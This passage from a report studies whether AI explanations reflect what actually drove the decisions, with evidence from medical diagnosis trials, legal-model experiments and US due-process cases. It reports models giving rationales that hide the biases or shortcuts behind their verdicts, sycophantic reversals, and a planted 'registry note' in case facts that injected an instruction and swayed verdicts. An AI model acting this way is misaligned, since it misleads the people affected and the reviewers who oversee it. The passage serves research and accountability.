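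The other method kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were all correct or all incorrect across the formats. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with a chain of thought, 95.8% with a list and 89.6% with the brief format, and the chain of thought had no significant advantage. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases. Because they are so high, GPT-4 was probably right in every case. If so, this comparison cannot show who would have caught an error.

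Even the striking result for the lists needs caution. GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in seven of its lists but made only four errors with a chain of thought, so the radiologists were not judging the same mistakes, and some mistakes are more tempting than others. Radiologists who reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own also counted as following the AI. Still, in three of the seven cases the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so doctors stop searching for others. The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so they apparently could not tell which one was misleading them.

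### Lay people and family doctors

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one model diagnosed photographs of skin and another, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who edited medical exam questions.) GPT-4V received the finished diagnosis and wrote reasons for it, so every written explanation was a post hoc rationalisation that could have named the features the first model used only by coincidence.

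The study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, had 776 main participants, 623 of them without medical training. These lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Each group saw the AI's diagnosis either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. The table shows how much seeing the AI's output changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

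| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map added | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation added | +13.4 | −21.1 |

News accounts, including Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, quote the figures in the last row. Most of both figures comes from the diagnosis itself. The written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away another 6.5 when it was wrong. The extra loss was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

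On these figures, whether the explanation improves overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the explanation changes overall accuracy by 4.8p − 6.5(1 − p) points, which is a gain when p is above about 58%. At the study's 83%, the explanation improved overall accuracy by about 3 points, even though it made people worse at catching errors. This calculation assumes that people react the same way however often the AI fails, but they might well become warier of a system that kept making mistakes.

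Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, but lay people did not seem to notice the difference in quality. When the AI was right, poor written explanations improved accuracy 11.7 points more than poor heat maps did. The misleading explanations mostly presented faint or ambiguous features as support for the diagnosis and seldom made anything up. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves differed in shape. The mole was slightly uneven, so a lay person would probably agree.

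Studies outside medicine have found similar results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including incorrect ones, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A coherent but unfaithful explanation has no such contradiction to alert the reader. Explanations can also increase reliance without being especially persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, while the most persuasive explanations had less effect.

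Xu and colleagues set 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming up to three possible conditions from a photograph. Their first choice was correct 11.5% of the time without AI, and using AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Doctors who saw only the AI's diagnosis gained 25.8 points and those who also read an explanation gained 17.7, but the difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that medical expertise protected them.

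That conclusion goes further than the data support. Accuracy that starts near 11.5% can't fall much. More importantly, accuracy doesn't change when a doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, even though the AI has misled the doctor. The share of doctors who switched to the AI's wrong answer would be a much better measure.

The study's measure of deference has a related problem. Participants were classed as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. But suppose a doctor ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of getting each case right. If the AI is wrong twice, the doctor will miss both cases 0.885² = 78% of the time, and so can easily be classed as deferential. This may partly explain why participants classed as deferential had done worse before seeing any AI advice.

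A comparison with 320 medical students avoids the difference in difficulty, because the students did the same task as the doctors. They relied on the AI more than the doctors did, and the share classed as deferential was 6.7 percentage points higher after adjustment. Experience may well explain this, since an experienced doctor can compare an explanation with what they already know, while the explanation may be most of the evidence a beginner has. However, weaker knowledge also makes a person more likely to be classed as deferential. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but not significantly so. That study grouped newly qualified radiographers with experienced ones, which could have hidden an effect of experience.

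One benefit of the written explanations was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or ask a colleague. For lay people, the written explanations weakened this match when the AI was wrong.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Some made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Others saw the output from the start, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the output hidden.

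Among lay people, seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among doctors, the largest rise was 19 points, in those who read written explanations. But the team divided 153 doctors into eight groups of about 19, so this rise amounts to three or four people. By the second round, accuracy was about the same in both orders, for lay people and doctors alike. The effect is plausible, because people often stay close to the first answer they see, but this trial is weak evidence for it in doctors.

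Spitzer and colleagues cite research that seems to support the opposite order. In that work, suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when doctors saw them before forming their own ideas, but made little difference afterwards. The two findings are compatible because, if early advice has more influence, it will do more good when it is right and more harm when it is wrong. The best order would then depend on how often the system is wrong and how serious its errors are.

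### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

AI's mistakes can still mislead doctors who have been trained to use it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

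Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. This is an average over all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The doctors could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

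Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. The trial's design cannot rule that out. Doctors would also do worse if they received a mistaken laboratory result or a misleading referral letter, and nobody would call that automation bias. To show that people trust machines too much, a trial would have to give some doctors the same wrong advice from a human colleague. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other.

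The remedy depends on why doctors accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI. If they trust machines more than they should, a warning might correct the habit. If they are reasonably relying on recommendations that are usually good, they need a way to tell which ones are bad.

A later trial gave some doctors that kind of information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw a behavioural nudge, a prompt meant to direct their attention without restricting their choice. The nudge stated how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and rated each recommendation with a number and a red, amber or green traffic light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language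 models from different families.

The doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effects of the two parts. It also does not show that the doctors examined the advice more carefully, since they may simply have trusted the light, which was itself produced by AI models. The light would fail where the rating models shared ChatGPT's mistake. It would also not expose a shortcut that led to the correct diagnosis, because that recommendation would deserve a green light.

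### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how often the AI was right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with the AI will raise their accuracy, even if it makes them less critical. In the formula above, p was 1, so the loss from wrong advice could not appear. Jabbour's team, by contrast, used biased models for half of the AI predictions, and their results look much worse for AI help in general.

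The comparison group matters as much. Spitzer's 12.2 points and Xu's 13 and 21 are differences between answers given with both an AI diagnosis and an explanation and answers given with neither, either by other people or earlier in the study. Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, the effect of adding Spitzer's chains of thought is smaller, at 7.2 points, and adding Xu's written explanations produces a gain of 4.8 points or a further loss of 6.5.

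The trials also tested different kinds of explanation. A heat map over the bones shows a flaw to anyone who can interpret it, a list gives the doctor options to choose from, and GPT-4V's paragraph gives reasons for a diagnosis that another model made. These may not have the same effect. GPT-4 and GPT-4V, which wrote the explanations for Spitzer's and Xu's trials, are also several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but these two trials don't show how well doctors catch the remaining ones.

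### What a trial of faithfulness would need

Most of these trials varied whether the advice or the explanation was correct, but not whether the explanation was faithful. Spitzer's team sorted GPT-4's explanations only by whether their medical content was correct.

A small test by He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, comes closer because it changed the explanation but kept the advice the same. Their system recommends insulin doses and lists the ten items in the patient's record that supposedly mattered most, with the size and direction of each effect. In the main experiment, eight clinicians set doses for 40 cases. Their average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose, and 0.89 with both the dose and the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was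 not significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose from 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations so that each item was shown with another item's effect. The clinicians still saw the AI's dose and did not know about the change. On a score combining accuracy and confidence, the explanations helped less and sometimes did harm, especially for the junior clinicians.

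This shows that the content of an explanation can matter even when the advice is unchanged. But the shuffled explanations were medically absurd as well as unfaithful. Experts had checked that none described a possible situation, even a rare one. A clinician who read critically, noticed the absurdity and lost confidence in a good dose would have scored worse.

The original explanations were not clearly faithful either. He and colleagues calculated them by fitting the list of effects to the insulin model's output, while penalising lists that conflicted with medical knowledge. Together, the penalties raised the overlap between the system's top ten items and the experts' choices from 58.6% to 80.6%, but they changed only the explanation, not the insulin model. One penalty applied to explanations that stressed missing records, so if the model did rely on a missing test result, that penalty would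 help to hide it.

Another experiment, *How do I fool you?* (2019), studied how misleading explanations of a bail model affected the trust of 47 law students.

A trial of faithfulness alone would vary only whether the explanation named the factor the model had used, keeping the patient, the diagnosis and the explanation's plausibility the same. For example, researchers could train a model to diagnose heart failure from chest X-rays, and use counterfactual tests to confirm that it relies on the size of the heart and ignores fluid in the lungs, though both are valid signs of the disease. One group of doctors would read an explanation that cites the large heart, a second would read one of equal length and confidence that cites the fluid, and a third would see only the diagnosis.

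On most X-rays the two rationales would probably have the same effect, since readers can't tell from the text which one is faithful. Their effects should differ when the factor the model used is misleading. For example, an X-ray taken from the front with a portable scanner can make a normal heart look large. Because of this, a model might wrongly diagnose heart failure in a patient whose lungs contain fluid from kidney failure. If the rationale cites the large heart, a doctor can notice how the image was taken and reject the diagnosis. If it cites the fluid instead, the doctor will look for fluid, find it and may well agree.

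The researchers would count how often each group accepted wrong diagnoses and rejected right ones. Afterwards, they could also ask the doctors which patients the model was likely to misdiagnose. If doctors accepted 45% of the wrong diagnoses with the unfaithful rationale and 30% with the faithful one, detecting the difference would take roughly 160 independent judgements of wrong diagnoses per group. The trial would need more than that because judgements by the same doctor are not independent.

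Adding one group to Jabbour's design would test what happens when an explanation hides a shortcut. Clinicians in that group would see the biased model's predictions with heat maps over the lungs, as if the model had used the proper evidence. This would not isolate the effect of faithfulness, because a map over the lungs is also more plausible than one over the bones. But unfaithfulness and plausibility would occur together in hospitals, and the result would show how much accuracy clinicians lose when a convincing explanation replaces one that reveals the fault.

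## Do legal language models depend on the authorities they cite?

Legal language models depend on the authorities they cite, but less than their rationales suggest. In the main test so far, small open models nearly always named the law in question, yet they often gave the same verdict when researchers replaced it with a different one.

A citation in a judgment is a claim about why the case came out as it did. A statute attaches a result to certain conditions, so a judge who finds those conditions met generally has to order that result, even if she would prefer another. If a higher court has already decided the same legal point, the judge has to follow that precedent or explain why the new case is different. The outcome should therefore depend on the authority, and a different rule could lead to a different verdict on the same facts. A losing party can then attack the judgment by showing that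 the statute doesn't apply or that a later court overruled the precedent. If a language model cites an authority it never used, the same attack only removes a reason that had no effect on the model's answer.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a paper on how well models report their influences, calls it an omission when a model leaves out something that influenced its answer, and a false attribution when the model credits something that did not. A legal rationale can contain both errors, for example by failing to mention that the defendant's dialect influenced the answer and citing a statute that did not.

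Both errors differ from an incorrect citation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models did well on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written judgment, where their faults included citing the wrong provisions. An examiner can catch a wrong citation by looking up the provision, but nobody could tell from the written judgment whether a correctly cited provision had affected the ruling.

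### Swapping the law and keeping the facts

Sadhu and colleagues ran the swap test described earlier on seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each comparison used about 30 cases. The table gives the range across models for the main comparison in each task. The last column covers only cases where the two questions have different correct answers.

| Task | What the team swapped | Verdicts that changed | Changed when the correct answers differ |
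|---|---|---|---|
| Did the state violate this article of the European Convention on Human Rights? | Article 8 for Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| Is this US Supreme Court opinion mainly about this subject? | Criminal procedure for economic activity | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Does this confidentiality agreement contain this term? | One term for another | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| Which holding fits this passage from a US decision? | The precedent's name for "Doe v. Roe" | 0–21.7% | Not applicable |

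The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. This was fairly easy, because the prompt told them to name an authority and included the name of the right one.

In the human-rights task, most of the models changed their verdict less than half the time. In the researchers' invented example of the detainee's medical letters, a model that ignored the article might find violations of both Article 8, on private life, and Article 3, on torture, because the staff behaved badly. A lawyer would probably notice the Article 3 mistake, since reading someone's letters is not torture. But the lawyer would have no reason to doubt the Article 8 answer, because it would name the right article, describe the right facts and reach the right verdict.

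### How many verdicts should have changed?

The third column of the table is hard to judge because two authorities can properly lead to the same verdict. In the Supreme Court task, each opinion has one main subject, and 15 of the 30 opinions concerned criminal procedure. A perfect model would change its answer on those 15 and on any others that concerned economic activity, so the correct rate of change is at least 50% but may be well below 100%. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, changed 76.7% of its answers and got 96.7% of the criminal-procedure questions right, so it may have been responding almost perfectly. Qwen3-14B changed only 30%, well below the 50% minimum. This task also tests the law least directly, because a subject area is not a statute or precedent.

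The last column is easier to interpret, since a perfect model would score 100% there. Restricting the cases in this way raised the share of changed verdicts for three of the five models tested on human rights, but none got much above half. The contract figures rose for every model, though each rests on only 10 to 12 agreements.

Even these figures don't separate models that ignore the cited article from models that try to apply it but sometimes get the law wrong, because both will fail to change some verdicts. If a model is right with probability a on each question, and its errors are independent, its two verdicts will differ with probability a² + (1 − a)², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. Llama-3.1-8B got 69.0% of the Article 8 questions right, so legal errors alone would reduce the share of verdicts it changed to about 57%. It changed 53.3%. Qwen3-8B got 88.9% right, which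 gives about 80%, but it changed only 48.1%. Legal errors could therefore explain Llama's result but probably not Qwen's, unless Qwen was far worse at Article 3 than at Article 8.

The article had some effect. For each model, swapping it changed more than twice as many verdicts as rewording the human-rights question without changing its meaning, which changed 13.8% to 23.3%. The other control, a made-up authority with no legal standing, changed 10.0% to 51.7%. Sadhu and colleagues treat this as a measure of general instability, but nobody can violate a provision that doesn't exist. Half of the cases in the sample were real violations of Article 8, so about half of the verdicts should change, and Qwen3-14B's 51.7% may be correct behavior rather than instability.

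The precedent task gives the lowest figures and the weakest evidence, because the passage often contains enough for a model to pick the right holding without the case name. Qwen3-8B's 0% also comes from only 18 usable cases. A stronger test would keep the name and change what the passage says the earlier court held.

Size and legal training did not clearly help. The 70-billion-parameter model changed 40.0% of its human-rights verdicts, which is in the middle of the range for the smaller models. The team had to rebuild Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning, from published parts, so the version they tested may differ from the original. It changed 33.3% of its verdicts, compared with 26.7% for the general model it was built on. With 30 cases per comparison, most of the differences between models could be due to chance, and the study did not test the leading closed models.

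No model settled on a verdict before first naming the authority. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that models restate the law as a formality and then decide mostly on the facts. In the main human-rights comparison, models named the authority again after settling on a verdict in 20% to 70% of outputs. This is weak evidence that they relied on it or didn't, because a model can keep using a rule without repeating its name.

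A final experiment added a fake "registry note" to the case facts, telling the model to find a violation whatever the facts were. Five models then found a violation 73.3% to 96.4% of the time. Many of these verdicts would have been the same without the note, which changed only 18.5% to 41.4% of verdicts. But the instruction could only make a difference where the model had originally found no violation. If all the changes were in those cases, the note overturned between about half and 85% of the findings of no violation. A party who hid such a line in a court filing could therefore win a case that the model would otherwise have decided against them.

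### When the facts change

A legal rationale should also change when the facts do. Jambula's FACET (2026), as summarised by Sadhu and colleagues, altered the facts of US tort cases, in which one person sues another for harm, and checked whether models revised the factors they cited as important. The models did so for moderately standard factors but not for the most standard ones, possibly because textbook factors appear in so many judgments in the training data that a model repeats them whatever the facts. In a negligence case, for example, it might still cite how foreseeable the accident was after an edit had made that irrelevant.

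Models also struggle to say which of several sources mattered most. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a set of documents on each of 200 general questions and asked which one, if removed, would change its decision the most. The researchers then removed the documents one at a time and found that the model had picked the right one on 26% of the questions. If several documents supported the same answer, removing any one of them may have had nearly the same effect, which would make the right one harder to identify. Legal briefs often cite several authorities for one point, so they would present the same difficulty.

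### How far advocates sway a model judge

A judge has to be open to the parties' arguments without just siding with the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how models handle this, using 15 appeals that had divided the human judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty model set-ups acted as judges, each deciding between two opposing arguments drawn at random from different advocates. Because chance determined which side an advocate argued, each advocate should have won about half the time if skill made no difference.

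The stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairings, the figure ranged from 63% with GPT-5-nano using minimal reasoning as the judge to 91% with DeepSeek's chat model. A judge that was harder to persuade was not always a better one. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, GPT-5-nano changed its decision in 58% of trials, so its decisions apparently did not depend on the arguments at all.

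For the other judges, reversing the order changed 11% to 38% of decisions. Suttle and Lillis compare these figures with how often each model gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments, and conclude that order mattered for almost all of them. But two runs disagree by chance more often than this comparison suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so by the calculation used earlier for repeated medical questions, two runs could disagree in up to 15% of trials, and chance alone could explain its 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree by chance in at most 6% of trials, but reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions. Order probably affected Claude, unless competing arguments made it less consistent in general.

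Claude's decisions also depended on how an argument was presented. In a separate test, the judges decided each case without arguments and then read one for the opposite side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its decision 11% of the time when it saw only the argument, but 55% of the time when the conversation also included its earlier decision. The facts and the legal argument were the same in both versions, so the law cannot explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user.

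Some of the advocates' influence was legitimate, since a better argument may also be legally sounder. When the researchers pitted an advocate against itself and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case, that side won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But the judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates' rankings are weak evidence, though, because the two agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

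The study scored which party won but didn't score the models' reasoning. Suttle and Lillis noticed that the winner a model named in its last line sometimes contradicted the reasoning above it, which a careful reader could catch. But if the reasoning supports the named winner, the losing party will find only legal points in the ruling, with no sign that reversing the order of the briefs would have reversed the result.

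### Traits that the law treats as irrelevant

A model's output can also depend on who the parties are. Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models' output contained prejudices about dialect that it did not contain about race. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models described African Americans fairly positively when the text stated their race, but negatively when only their dialect suggested it. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained on human feedback. That training may have taught the models to avoid negative statements about race without removing the negative association.

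Those models are old, but newer ones show the same effect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All of them rated texts in African American Vernacular English as less professional than texts in Standard American English, and their writers as less educated. Sixteen also rated the writers as less intelligent, though the difference was statistically significant for only 11. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) found that ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words in judgments about housing, and that the associations were generally worst for Nigerian Pidgin. They warn that an auditor who reads only the generated text would miss such biases. None of these experiments involved a court, but a witness statement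 given to a model could contain the same dialect features.

The largest legal test, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), concerns sentencing in China. It turned 1,100 real judgments into 177,100 versions by changing details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. It left out crimes for which a detail could be legally relevant, as the defendant's occupation could be in a bribery case. On average, changing a detail altered the model's sentence in more than 15% of cases.

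Some of those changes were random, so Hu and colleagues looked for details that pushed sentences consistently in one direction. They tested 96 values of these details for each model. At their looser threshold, chance alone would make about ten look significant, and 14 of 15 models had significantly more than that. The defendant's wealth mattered in 10 of 13 models and the victim's age in only one. Where sex had an effect, women generally received shorter sentences, and defendants registered as rural residents tended to receive longer ones.

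The models were poor at sentencing, missing the real sentence by an average of 65 months, and most were small or medium-sized models without reasoning training. Better models may behave differently, but they may not be fairer. In this sample, more accurate models showed more biases, perhaps because they had learned them from real judgments. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) found that ChatGPT showed stereotypes about nationality when it made immigration decisions, despite safeguards against discrimination.

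### Whether the reasons mention the trait

Hu and colleagues compared only the sentences the models gave, so their results don't show whether the models' rationales mentioned what had influenced those sentences. The clearest evidence on that comes from outside the courts. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that proposes traits, varies them, and flags those that shift a model's decisions without appearing as a justification in its chain of thought. Across seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, the system found such hidden biases over gender, race, religion and ethnicity. It also found some that the researchers had not specified in advance, including biases over fluency in Spanish and how formally an applicant wrote.

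In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married earned over $50,000 a year, and gave her job as the main reason. When researchers changed her race to Black and her marital status to divorced but kept her job the same, the model reversed its prediction, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls this example especially misleading, but argues that explanations usually help people predict what a model will do. The researchers changed both traits at once, so the example doesn't show which one mattered.

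An explanation that omits a trait can still be faithful. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested models that grade writing by adding irrelevant details about the writers. The models almost never mentioned the writer's age, even though it strongly affected their verdicts. They also never mentioned gender, but it had no consistent effect, so leaving it out was correct. Auditors therefore have to measure a trait's influence before treating its absence from the reasons as a fault.

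*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to combining all the parts of such a test in law. Twenty leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, played jurors in 500 invented US criminal cases and produced 432,000 verdicts with brief reasons. The defendant's background varied while the facts and evidence of each case stayed the same. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose background was opposite to their own. But the prompts assigned each juror a background and a political leaning, so the models may partly have been imitating prejudices they associated with those roles.

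The way Wu collected the reasons also makes them less useful for judging faithfulness. After giving each verdict, the model checked it against the stated reasons and made a new decision if the two were inconsistent. This removes reasons that clearly fail to support the verdict, but leaves those that support it convincingly while omitting the defendant's background. Wu has published the data, so other researchers could take the cases in which only the defendant's background changed the verdict and count how many of the reasons mention it.

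## Why does due process need the real reasons for a decision?

Due process needs the real reasons because people challenge a decision by disputing its stated reasons, and disproving a reason that had no effect can't change the result. Due process is the legal guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty, property or benefits. In the United States, it comes from the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Some statutes add a right to an explanation, but the constitutional and agency cases show most clearly what reasons are for.

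In an invented case, a woman with a damaged spine receives a disability benefit from a federal agency. At her periodic review, an AI system reads her file, recommends ending the payments and drafts a letter, which an official signs. The letter gives the medical reason that she can sit for six hours a day and so could do desk work. But the system based its recommendation on the name of the free clinic that treats her. The clinic's overworked doctors used to send incomplete forms, so the agency refused many of their patients, and the system learned the pattern. It uses the clinic's name as a proxy, or stand-in, for missing evidence, even though her forms are complete. Most of the clinic's patients are Black, so this shortcut mainly harms Black claimants.

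The woman waits two months to see a specialist, who finds that she can't sit for more than twenty minutes. She sends the agency his report. The official runs the system again, and it still recommends refusal, but the stated reason is now that she could do light work that lets her stand and move about. She disproves that too. Her file still contains the clinic's name, and a third letter cites her housework.

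### What stated reasons are for

People use the stated reason for a decision to work out what to contest. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients challenged the way New York City ended their payments. The Court held that, before payments stop, recipients must receive notice detailing the reasons and a chance to confront witnesses and present evidence, because officials may have the facts wrong or may misapply a rule to them. A woman whose forms were complete could show this in five minutes, but she wouldn't know to do so unless someone told her that the decision depended on them. The officials in *Goldberg* argued that most recipients accepted the loss of their benefits without a challenge, and a convincing false reason would give people even less cause to object.

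Reasons also let a higher body review the decision. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Frankfurter wrote that courts can't review an agency's action unless they know the considerations behind it. A court doesn't usually decide a benefits case afresh. It must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, as Justice Powell noted in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). If the woman had gone to court after the first letter, the judge would have looked for evidence that she could sit for six hours, found the medical report and upheld the refusal. Nobody would have reviewed the use of the clinic's name. Courts will uphold more of a model's decisions under this kind of review as the model gets better at choosing reasons that fit the file.

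A third purpose is to constrain the decision-maker. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court held that a decision must rest only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and that the decision-maker should show this by stating the reasons and the evidence relied on. Having to write reasons can also change a decision. An official who wanted to refuse everyone from the clinic would have to look for a lawful ground in each file, and might find none and grant the benefit. This works only if the search for a reason can fail. In the experiments by Turpin and colleagues, models wrote explanations supporting whichever answer a biased prompt had led them to. Having to give reasons constrains a system much less if it can write a respectable argument for either result.

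Finally, reasons guide later cases. If being able to sit for six hours rules out the benefit, a lawyer can advise the next claimant, and people in the same condition can expect the same result. But the hypothetical system would pay a man from another clinic who can also sit for six hours. Anyone who relied on the agency's letters would predict its decisions badly. Worse, officials might treat the letters as precedents and start refusing people because they can sit for six hours, even though that wasn't the real reason for the earlier decisions.

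### How much procedure the Constitution requires

*Goldberg* required a hearing before welfare payments stopped, because recipients may have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews*, the Court declined to extend that right to disability benefits. The agency had written to Eldridge, a disability recipient, that his diabetes was under control, that his back no longer severely limited his movement and that he had no emotional problems that would rule out all work. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back. The agency stopped his payments, and he sued for a hearing before any cut-off.

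Powell, writing for the majority, weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Powell concluded that Eldridge could wait for his hearing because eligibility for disability benefits doesn't depend on financial need, medical reports settle most cases, and claimants who eventually win receive the missed payments. But he also relied on the agency's practice of disclosing its tentative conclusion, its reasons and a summary of the evidence, which let claimants respond to the precise issues that the decision-maker considered crucial. If the stated reasons are untrue, claimants lose that safeguard, and the procedure carries a greater risk of error than the one the Court approved.

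The Court also considered how often claimants won on appeal. The parties' figures ranged from 3.3% of all refusals to 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions, and Powell gave them limited weight. Unfaithful rationales would make such figures even less useful, because reviewers would seldom reverse a decision that came with a convincing reason. People could then mistake a low reversal rate for a sign of accuracy.

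The three factors might support a new safeguard, such as rerunning each refused claim with the clinic's name changed. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims a year and can test each one for $5. The tests would cost $50,000. If they found 100 wrongful refusals, the cost would be $500 for each, much less than years of lost benefits. However, Powell wrote that due process rules depend on the risk of error in cases generally, not in rare exceptions. The woman would therefore need evidence that the shortcut affected many claims, and someone would first have to suspect that the clinic's name was affecting decisions.

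### Judging an agency on its own grounds

In *Chenery*, a company's managers bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, was considering plans to reorganise the company. Although the SEC found no fraud, it approved a plan that required the managers to give up those shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, while other holders could exchange theirs for stock in the new company. The SEC believed that principles set by the courts required this, but the Supreme Court found that they did not.

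The SEC then defended its order by citing its long experience with reorganisations. This was a better argument, but the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order, so the Court refused to uphold the order on that ground. Lawyers call such late arguments post hoc rationalisations, and the term has much the same meaning for language models.

This rule protects the woman less than it might seem to. *Chenery* stops an agency from replacing a bad reason with a good one later, but a model can supply the good one on the day of the decision. Courts normally find an agency's grounds in its own written explanation, and the medical reason was in her letter from the start.

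Winning under *Chenery* may also achieve little. In the Court's second *Chenery* decision, in 1947, Justice Murphy wrote that the SEC had re-examined the problem, revised its rationale and reached the same result. This time, the Court upheld it. Justice Black had complained in his 1943 dissent that the Court could only make the SEC use more words. His complaint would apply more strongly to an AI system, which can write a new rationale in seconds without reconsidering anything.

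### Contrived reasons

In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2019) rejected a reasonable explanation because it was not the real one. The Secretary of Commerce wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court found that the evidence supported his choice. Without the question, the Census Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if it asked.

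But the internal record didn't match the explanation. The Secretary began working towards the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it, but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale". Commerce officials approached two other offices before the Justice Department agreed to request the question, and they helped write its letter. The majority concluded that the stated reason seemed contrived and that accepting it would make judicial review an "empty ritual". A model that receives a finished decision and writes an explanation for it has much the same task as the policy director.

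Under the ruling, the Supreme Court wouldn't set aside a decision solely because the agency had unstated reasons alongside its stated one. A decision can therefore stand if its stated rationale is incomplete, but not if the rationale is unfaithful. If the AI system had relied on both the medical report and the clinic's name, the woman would need a different argument, such as that the agency had used an improper factor.

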